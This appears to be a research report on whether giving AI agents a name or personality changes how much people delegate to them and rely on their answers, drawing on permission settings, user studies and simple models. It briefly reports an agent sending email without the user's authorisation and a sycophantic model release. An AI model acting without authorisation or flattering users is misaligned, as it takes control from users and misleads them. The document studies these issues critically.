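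## Do people hand more tasks and permissions to an agent with a character?

No study seems to have directly tested whether people give an agent more tasks or wider permissions because it has a character. One survey links human-like voices to lower perceived security risk, but people who feel safer won't necessarily let an agent connect to their bank account. The best data on what people actually permit come from a coding agent whose more experienced users gave it more freedom. The agent kept the same name throughout, so the data can't show whether a name affects how much freedom users give.

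Users have less chance to correct an agent's mistakes when they give it permission to act than when they review a finished document. A manager who spots an error in a draft can fix it, but someone who lets an agent send email may first hear of a mistake from the recipient.

### What a user hands over

A user delegates to a personal agent by connecting accounts, deciding what the agent may do on its own with each one, and answering its requests for approval. Afterwards, the user can review a record of what the agent did.

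Suppose Priya wants her dot to claim a refund on a television that has become cheaper, one of the uses OpenAI advertises. She connects her email so that the dot can find the receipt, and then chooses how much it may do there. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels for connected apps in general:

| Setting | What ChatGPT does without asking | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
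| Always ask | Nothing | Reading information and making changes |
| Allow read actions | Reads information | Making changes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Anything it rates as low-risk | Some higher-risk actions, though it may refuse them outright |
| Allow all actions | Any action the app supports | Nothing further |

Priya allows the dot only to read her email. It finds the receipt and drafts a message to the shop, and an approval card shows her the proposed action. She can decline or allow it once. For some personal accounts, she can also choose "Always allow", which covers future actions. If she does, she makes a lasting decision about her email while thinking about a television.

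OpenAI makes the broadest permissions slightly harder to grant. A user can't normally choose "Allow all actions" as the default for every app at once, and "Always allow" isn't available for actions that need extra safety review. Choosing a stricter setting does not fully withdraw access, because the account stays connected. For dots, OpenAI adds a separate check before the agent acts and "Custom Rules" that users set themselves, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

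Muse plans a task itself and carries it out once the user has authorised it (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Some security specialists object to how much access such an agent needs. ABC News reports that Patrick Wardle, a co-founder of the Objective-See foundation, told users not to install Muse because attackers could exploit its access to take over their "digital life". Reading every approval card wouldn't remove that risk, because the risk depends on what the user has connected to Muse.

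Grok Bot, a rival agent, shows how much the default settings matter. An automatic review lets most of its actions run and asks the user about the rest. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* explains that "Always allow" saves a standing rule, and that after 20 rules, each new one replaces the oldest. If a background task needs approval and the user doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the bot does not act. But the bot can pay with a saved bank card without asking each time, so someone who wants to approve every payment has to avoid saving one.

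Two agents with equally charming characters could therefore have very different permissions because their settings differ. Comparing how many people buy things through Muse and through Grok Bot would reveal little about how their mascots affect delegation.

### How Puck got more access

Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes setting up a dot and naming it Puck, after the sprite in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. Puck started with its own virtual computer and no access to anything else, and asked for permission when a task required another tool. Voorhees thought the requests "felt natural", didn't find them annoying, and became comfortable letting Puck do more. Within days, Voorhees was using it more and more.

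A persona might have contributed to this, because a request for access may feel less like a security warning when it comes from a colourful character the user named. But Voorhees credits the pacing, and OpenAI could pace a nameless agent's requests the same way.

Requesting permissions gradually helps oversight, because people can judge a permission better when they know what it is for. A long list of permissions at sign-up encourages people to accept everything. But gradual requests may also lead people to grant more than they would have if asked for everything at once. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. About 17% of those approached for the first time agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign on the same subject. Later studies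 generally found much weaker effects, and nobody knows how well the result applies to software permissions.

Usefulness also explains some of the access that Voorhees gave Puck. A dot can't open files on the user's own computer until the user allows it, and at launch it could connect to only one Mac at a time. Voorhees works on one Mac and runs scripts on two others, and was frustrated at having to authorise each machine separately when switching Puck between them. Voorhees wanted to grant more access than the product easily allowed, for a practical reason unrelated to Puck's face.

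The review covers one technology journalist's first few days with a dot. It records permissions Voorhees actually granted rather than intentions, but there was no plain agent to compare with Puck. Checking the work later was also a problem. A "Recent Activity" screen lists what the dot has done, but the search function didn't cover the conversation itself, so Voorhees had to find earlier results by scrolling back through it, and the conversation gets longer as a user delegates more.

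### Feeling safer with a human-like voice

Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and colleagues surveyed 277 people who used voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, according to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*. Those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was linked to lower perceived risk only through enjoyment.

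The relationship was also curved: perceived risk fell faster as people felt more comfortable. If this is a real effect of design, making an already pleasant voice slightly more pleasant could reduce perceived risk more than improving a dull one. But with 277 people, the shape of the curve probably depends on a fairly small number at the extremes.

The university's headline overstates the evidence. Chen's team did not assign the voices at random, so their survey can't show what caused what. It also leaves out people who gave up their assistant. The survey on cute agents has the same two weaknesses. Chen's survey measured perceptions and intentions, and did not record whether anyone connected an account, bought something by voice or changed a privacy setting.

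Reani and colleagues proposed a similar chain for financial advisers, with trust as the link instead of enjoyment, but the human-like cues in their experiment did not detectably raise trust. A lifelike voice might also make people see more risk by reminding them that a device is listening.

Even if a human-like voice affects permissions through a series of real effects, the overall effect may be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a voice one standard deviation more human-like raises enjoyment by 0.4 standard deviations, each standard deviation of enjoyment lowers perceived risk by 0.4, and each standard deviation of lower perceived risk raises the permissions people grant by 0.4. Even with these fairly generous numbers, the voice would raise permissions by only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which would be very hard to notice.

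### Telling an agent secrets and letting it share them

Experiments on self-disclosure come closer to measuring what people do, because researchers can observe whether people reveal something. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) cites research by Lee and colleagues in which people shared more personal details with a chatbot that displayed emotions. In the clothing retailer and freight platform findings, customers and drivers also told human-like bots more.

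People may tell a friendly agent things they don't want it to pass on. For example, someone might discuss a medical appointment with it but not want it to explain their absence to their employer. *It's My Agent, Not Me* predicts that people will be more cautious with private information when an agent gathers and sends it for them, because they give up control over the final message. If so, giving an agent a character could lead people to confide in it more without making them more willing to let it speak for them.

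People may also become stricter after a bad experience. The same paper describes research in which users who noticed an agent sharing information inappropriately trusted it less and immediately became more cautious about letting it handle any communication involving personal information. A pleasant character might delay or soften this reaction, but testing that would require an experiment in which the agent makes such a mistake.

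### What people want to delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 Americans said how much of various everyday and work tasks they would want an AI agent to do. Their answers depended heavily on the task. They wanted more automation if they trusted the AI more, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less if they feared losing personal fulfilment. Many were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as they kept the final decision.

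People who trust AI more also tend to want to delegate more to it, which is encouraging for companies that hope to benefit from a likeable character. But these are stated preferences, and the link with trust is only a correlation. Someone who has used AI successfully to plan meals may both trust it and want to delegate meal planning because of that experience.

The survey also suggests that a single measure of "delegation" would obscure the difference between how much work people assign an agent and how much authority they give it. A person might let an agent write every email but send none, and another might let it send routine replies but never deal with a client. A character could conceivably make people assign more work without giving the agent more authority.

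*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey. Their permission decisions depended on the scope of the request, the risk, the task and the environment. They also cared whether they could undo an action and work out later what had happened. How closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, time and fatigue. These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and they may make it sound more orderly than it is.

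People sometimes realise they didn't want an agent to do something only after it has done it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used a general-purpose agent for five tasks and mostly rated its output as successful. Yet some regretted that it had acted without their authorisation, especially when it sent an email. The paper calls this "delegation regret". One student had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to pause first.

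The students were responding to actions the agent had taken, so this is better evidence than an answer to a hypothetical question. It still measures how they felt afterwards rather than what they would permit next time. The paper attributes the regret to lack of authorisation rather than poor quality. But the email task also had the lowest average success rating (3.70, compared with at least 4.30 for the others), so some students may have disliked the email itself as well as the agent's decision to send it.

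### How oversight changes with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, has kept the same name while people have got used to it. By default, users must approve each action by hand. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people use Claude Code, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces.

Unlike the surveys, the figures on these approvals record what people did. The Decoder reports that new users switched the approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions of use, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the research.

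But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. This suggests that people keep supervising as they gain experience, but many seem to move from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

But users can interrupt more often per turn without supervising the agent more closely. Suppose a new user's typical turn contains 5 actions and an experienced user's contains 20. The new user would then interrupt about once per 100 actions, and the experienced user about once per 220. The new user has also approved most of the agent's actions beforehand, while the experienced user may only have seen them scroll past.

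Anthropic describes the growth in automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that people may just be changing the default setting to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who give up after ten. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but that could be as much because the agent improved as because users relaxed. The data are almost a year old, and agents have improved a lot since.

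A new persona can't explain these changes, because Claude Code didn't get one. The data can't rule out that users grew fonder of Claude over time, but a simpler explanation is that approving things is tedious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. This doesn't necessarily mean users are careless. If 20 requests in every 1,000 are harmful and users refuse 70, they might be refusing all 20 harmful ones or none of them. To find out, researchers would need to know which requests users should have refused.

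Removing a prompt can also be sensible. Suppose an agent sends 500 emails a year for a user who values their time at $30 an hour. Reading each one takes 12 seconds, which costs $50 a year. If one email in 500 contains a mistake that would cost $200, and the user catches half of such mistakes, reading them saves $100 a year on average, so it is worth continuing. If the agent becomes half as likely to make a mistake, reading the emails saves only $50, the same as it costs, and the user might reasonably stop.

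That user needs a fairly accurate idea of how often the agent makes mistakes. If a friendly character makes the agent seem twice as reliable as it is, the user will stop reading too early. If users stop reading because they are bored, replacing the character with a plain icon won't help. Companies are moving some of the checking into software, as with Muse's Sentinel and Grok Bot's automatic review. Users then see fewer prompts, but they also depend on the software to catch actions they would have refused.

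### Randomising the character and the requests

To measure a character's effect, a company could give some new users an agent with a name and a face and others the same agent with a plain label. It could separately randomise whether the agent asks for all its permissions at setup or only as tasks require them. The model, the wording of the requests and the default settings would have to stay the same. The company would record which accounts people connected, how often they chose "Always allow", how long they looked at each approval card, and which permissions they later withdrew.

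Suppose 30% of people would give the plain agent standing permission to send email, and 35% would give it to the agent with a character. The company would need about 1,400 people with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same 2,800 people could also be used to test for an equally large effect of pacing. Testing whether the character has more influence when requests come gradually would take about 11,000 people, because the company would have to compare one difference with another.

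Some permissions are worth granting, so counting them would not be enough. The agent could ask for one permission its task needs, such as reading receipts for a refund, and one it doesn't need, such as access to the user's contacts. The company would block any use of the unneeded permission. If the character made people more willing to grant only the needed permission, it would help them delegate. If it made them more willing to grant both, they would be judging the agent by its manner rather than by what it asked for.

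## Can an assistant have a personality without distorting how much people rely on it?

An assistant can probably have a personality without distorting reliance, as long as something other than the personality helps users decide which answers to doubt. Researchers have tried assistants that admit uncertainty, personas meant to get people to look at sources, and procedures that make users give their own answer before seeing the assistant's. The methods that improved decisions most also made the assistant less appealing or harder to use.

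### Why a friendly tone can't separate right answers from wrong ones

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, where operators had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise. It separates an operator's ability to tell the two apart from their threshold, which is how strong a blip must be before they report it. Users of an assistant similarly have to decide whether an answer is good enough to accept.

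Suppose each answer gives the user an impression of its quality. These impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so many wrong answers look better than many correct ones. If the user accepts every answer whose impression is above a threshold *t*, they accept a share Φ(1 − *t*) of correct answers and Φ(−*t*) of wrong ones, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

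An assistant's name or friendly tone is the same whether its answer is right or wrong. If it makes every answer seem half a point better, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold for accepting an answer from 0.5 to 0. The table shows the results for 100 answers, of which 90 are right. A mistake is either rejecting a right answer, which has a penalty of 1, or accepting a wrong one, which has a penalty of 10.

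| Assistant | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (threshold 0.5) | 69% | 31% | 31 | 59 |
| Friendly (threshold 0) | 84% | 50% | 19 | 64 |
| Plain, with errors easier to spot | 77% | 23% | 23 | 43 |

The friendly tone prevents more than a third of the mistakes but increases the total harm they do. It would reduce the harm if accepting a wrong answer were less than about seven times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of restaurant suggestions, but probably not of drug doses.

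More generally, if a share *p* of answers is right and accepting a wrong answer is *r* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best threshold is 0.5 + ln[*r*(1 − *p*)/*p*]. In this example, the best threshold is about 0.6, so the plain assistant's user is already close to it. If both mistakes were equally bad, the best threshold would be −1.7, and the user should accept nearly every answer.

In the table's last row, the average impressions of right and wrong answers are 1.5 points apart instead of 1, and the threshold is midway between them. This reduces both mistakes and cost compared with the first row. Adding or removing a name can't widen the gap. Apple's plain Siri might make people warier of its correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

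The example assumes that the tone leaves the answers unchanged, whereas training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate.

As with Marta's invoices, the threshold can change without showing up in overall accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection to show that an interface's design can cause such a change, even in experts.

### Users who start out too wary

A persona that makes people more willing to accept an assistant's answers could help if they currently reject too many correct ones, and there is some evidence that they do. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right,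 and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

In about 21 of every 100 judgements, the AI was right and the person initially wrong, and in about 13 it was the reverse. A rough calculation from the pooled figures suggests that if a persona removed people's bias against advice without changing their ability to judge it, they would follow about 58% of the correct advice and resist about 58% of the wrong advice. They would get five more of the 21 right and three fewer of the 13. That is a modest net gain if all errors are equally serious, but a net loss if following wrong advice is twice as serious as ignoring correct advice.

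But people may be much less wary of a fluent chatbot. In the disagreements Berger and colleagues analysed, participants had formed their own view before considering the advice, which often came from a simple classifier. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong answers. A persona that made those users more willing to accept its answers would probably harm them.

Both this defence of personas and the worry about them depend on a persona changing the threshold. In the larger experiments, names, faces and friendly styles had little or no effect on trust, so for many products the benefit and the harm may both be small.

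### A character that admits doubt

A character could help users tell right answers from wrong ones if it sounded confident when the model was likely to be right and doubtful when it wasn't. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people respond to such wording. They relied on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time, compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, so each phrase probably had about 25 ratings, and the difference between "fairly" and "pretty" could easily be chance.

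The signal detection example can show how much such wording might help. Suppose the friendly assistant hedges on half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and the user raises their threshold from 0 to 1 whenever it hedges. The user then makes 21 mistakes with a total cost of 50, both lower than with the plain assistant. If the assistant hedged just as often but at random, the user would make 23 mistakes with a total cost of 64, no better than with no hedging.

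The search-engine experiment that Yazan and colleagues cite tested hedging on 404 people in the United States, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a mock AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The percentages below are the researchers' model estimates.

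| Group | Final answers correct | Agreed with the engine | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, no hedging | 64% | 81% | 3.25 |
| Engine, impersonal hedging | 68% | 78% | 3.36 |
| Engine, first-person hedging | 73% | 75% | 2.91 |
| No engine | 74% | – | – |

First-person hedging clearly improved people's accuracy but made them less willing to use the engine. Impersonal hedging didn't reduce their willingness, but its smaller gain in accuracy could be chance. A company that cares about subscriptions might therefore choose the impersonal wording and give up some of the accuracy benefit. Saying "I" did not make the engine seem more human, so the first person's advantage doesn't seem to come from anthropomorphism.

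The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't have used them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges may have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves on about 34% of questions when the engine hedged and 23% when it didn't.

Random hedges would help less in a more accurate assistant, so it matters more that such an assistant hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong. Within the first-person group, when the engine hedged, people's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on questions it got right and about 8 points higher on those it got wrong. These estimates are exploratory, but if the engine had been right 90% of the time, the same changes would have made people about 2 points less accurate overall.

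Getting an assistant to hedge only on the answers that warrant it is a hard technical problem. *Relying on the Unreliable* describes models as reluctant to express uncertainty, and Ibrahim and colleagues judge that current models still can't do so reliably. They see promise in several methods, including sampling-based ones, in which a developer has a model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt.

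### A character that people can predict

Another defence of giving assistants a personality draws on developers' published descriptions of their models' characters. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest, and to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. In the introduction, Anthropic also argues that Claude will probably reason with human concepts anyway, because it learned from human text, and that encouraging certain human-like qualities "may be actively desirable".

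OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a public framework for how models should behave. OpenAI described the default style in an earlier version as warm, empathetic and helpful. The Spec also covers honesty and factual accuracy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests of how well models follow it.

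If these documents work as intended, an assistant's character should be consistent and its behaviour easier to predict, which would help users delegate. Someone who knows that an agent always asks before sending an email can safely let it write drafts. But users can predict an assistant's manner without being able to predict its errors. Priya may know exactly how her assistant will greet her and still not know that it misreads tables. A consistent character helps her judge its answers only if the consistent trait is related to accuracy, such as a habit of admitting doubt.

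The documents also describe how developers want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. Lawfare similarly notes that the approach depends on the developer successfully training the model to follow the document, even in situations nobody anticipated. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

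Anthropic considers reliance on an assistant acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This is a sensible way to judge dependence, but it doesn't guarantee that people's reliance matches the assistant's accuracy. Marta might endorse leaving invoices to her assistant because she doesn't know how many it gets wrong.

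Researchers could test the argument about predictability by giving people an assistant with either a consistent or a changeable manner for a week, with both versions equally accurate. They would then pay participants to predict which of 20 new tasks their assistant would get right. If people who had used the consistent version predicted no better than the others, companies would need another reason to give an assistant a consistent character.

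### Personas meant to make people check

A persona might encourage users to look for information about an answer themselves instead of giving it to them. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tested whether people would open an assistant's sources more often if its persona was friendly rather than scientific. They expected the scientific persona to sound so certain that people wouldn't bother to check.

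The 57 participants went through a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health with an assistant called Coda. The friendly version used humour and emoji, while the scientific version used statistics and technical terms. Both made the same claims, including one planted error, and linked each of their three answers to two accurate sources. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

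Two-thirds of the participants (38 of 57) opened no links. Participants with the friendly persona loaded source pages more often, but the persona alone had no detectable effect on how many different links people opened, so the extra visits may have come from people returning to the same pages. The personas also made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with Coda, how many questions they got right or how much they trusted it. People who used the friendly version were no less satisfied (7.79, compared with 7.57 for the scientific version).

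Even the increase in visits is uncertain. Four people visited the source pages more than 20 times each, and the variance of the visit counts was about 16 times their average. The statistical method assumes the two are roughly equal, so here it makes chance differences look more significant than they are. The analysis also fitted 17 terms to data from only 57 people.

Participants with low health literacy did the opposite, clicking more links with the scientific persona. Degachi and colleagues think these participants may have found that persona harder to understand and looked to the sources for help. They suggest that an assistant for this group could sound warm when it is confident and colder and more scientific when it isn't. That would make the tone depend on how likely the answer is to be right, but it would also make the least reliable answers the hardest to read for the people who already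 struggle most with health information. The researchers acknowledge that designers would have to weigh this approach against accessibility.

Links can reassure people who never open them. One participant was satisfied with Coda partly because it provided sources, but hadn't checked any. Another used chatbots specifically to get information in one place. Permanent warnings, which like a name are the same for every answer, may not help much more. Degachi and colleagues cite research in which disclaimers about an agent's limitations did not change trust.

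An unfriendly persona might make people more sceptical. *AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) describes a study in which a voice assistant guided experienced operators at a pharmaceutical manufacturer through maintenance tasks. The assistant spoke either as a supportive colleague or as the machine under repair, which gave short, direct orders. Trust ratings did not differ detectably between the two personas. The operators seemed to second-guess the machine persona more, and one became angry and then "defiant". But people also called it cold and even aggressive, and Vasiliu and Guarese warn that workers may avoid an assistant they dislike.

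Second-guessing is useful only when the instructions are wrong, and the study did not test whether operators caught errors. Neither persona caused anyone to fail a task. Nearly all the operators read out a "secure password" when the assistant asked for it, although nobody had told them to. The company's endorsement may have influenced them more than either persona did. Vasiliu and Guarese suggest starting beginners with a human-like assistant and gradually removing the human-like cues as they gain experience. They present this as an untested idea.

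### Personality that users set themselves

Companies could let users choose an assistant's personality, as OpenAI partly does with ChatGPT's settings. This might help users judge how much to rely on the assistant, because someone who has set it to be warmer knows why it sounds warm and may be less likely to mistake the warmth for a sign of quality.

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight personality sliders, including vibrancy, engagement, decency and subservience. Each slider had five settings. Participants set them all at the start and could then change one per turn as they discussed a stressful week, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, or a difficult team at work. The personality people wanted varied with the task, but they generally wanted the chatbot to be engaging, helpful and decent.

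Participants valued the control, saw the chatbot as more human-like and reported more trust. These results are promising for a company that wants satisfied users, but they don't show that trust became more accurate, because the conversations had no right answers and no planted errors to catch. The experiment also compared different tasks rather than comparing adjustable personalities with fixed ones, so the extra trust may have come from spending a pleasant hour with a capable chatbot rather than from using the sliders.

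Turning up a chatbot's vibrancy slider mostly changes its tone, but turning up subservience is riskier because it could make the chatbot agree with a user who is wrong. A company could let users choose the tone but not how readily the chatbot disagrees with them. It would lose some users who prefer to hear that they are right.

### Making people answer first

A persona can't influence a judgement the user makes before seeing the assistant's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" methods in a study of 199 people. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Overall, people were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these methods than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

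However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. These designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than people who don't, and the second group may need the help more. A company that introduced such a step would probably get complaints, and many users would try to switch it off.

Committing to an answer may also make people stubborn, which could partly explain why participants in the datasets Berger and colleagues combined ignored so much correct advice. If so, the method reduces overreliance partly by making people less willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, as an unfriendly persona might.

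Berger and colleagues propose keeping the human and AI judgements separate. One person and the AI each decide alone. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure with existing data and found it 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It did better in all ten datasets, though in one the advantage was only 0.2 points.

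A second person had to break the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. This happened in about a third of cases, so each additional correct decision required roughly seven extra human judgements. People did better under this system than with AI advice if the second person was average or better at the task, but slightly worse if the second person was poor at it.

The procedure doesn't improve every kind of decision, either. It was about 10 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. By a rough calculation from the pooled results, the tiebreakers were barely better than people who received AI advice at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they sided with the AI much more often. If endorsing an AI's error does more than about three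 times as much harm as overruling a correct answer, the advantage disappears.

Someone who asks a dot for a presentation won't draft one first, but before opening the slides they could write down part of the answer, such as last quarter's revenue from the original spreadsheet. That takes a minute and would expose a wrong revenue figure however charming the dot is, though it wouldn't reveal that the dot had left out a customer complaint.
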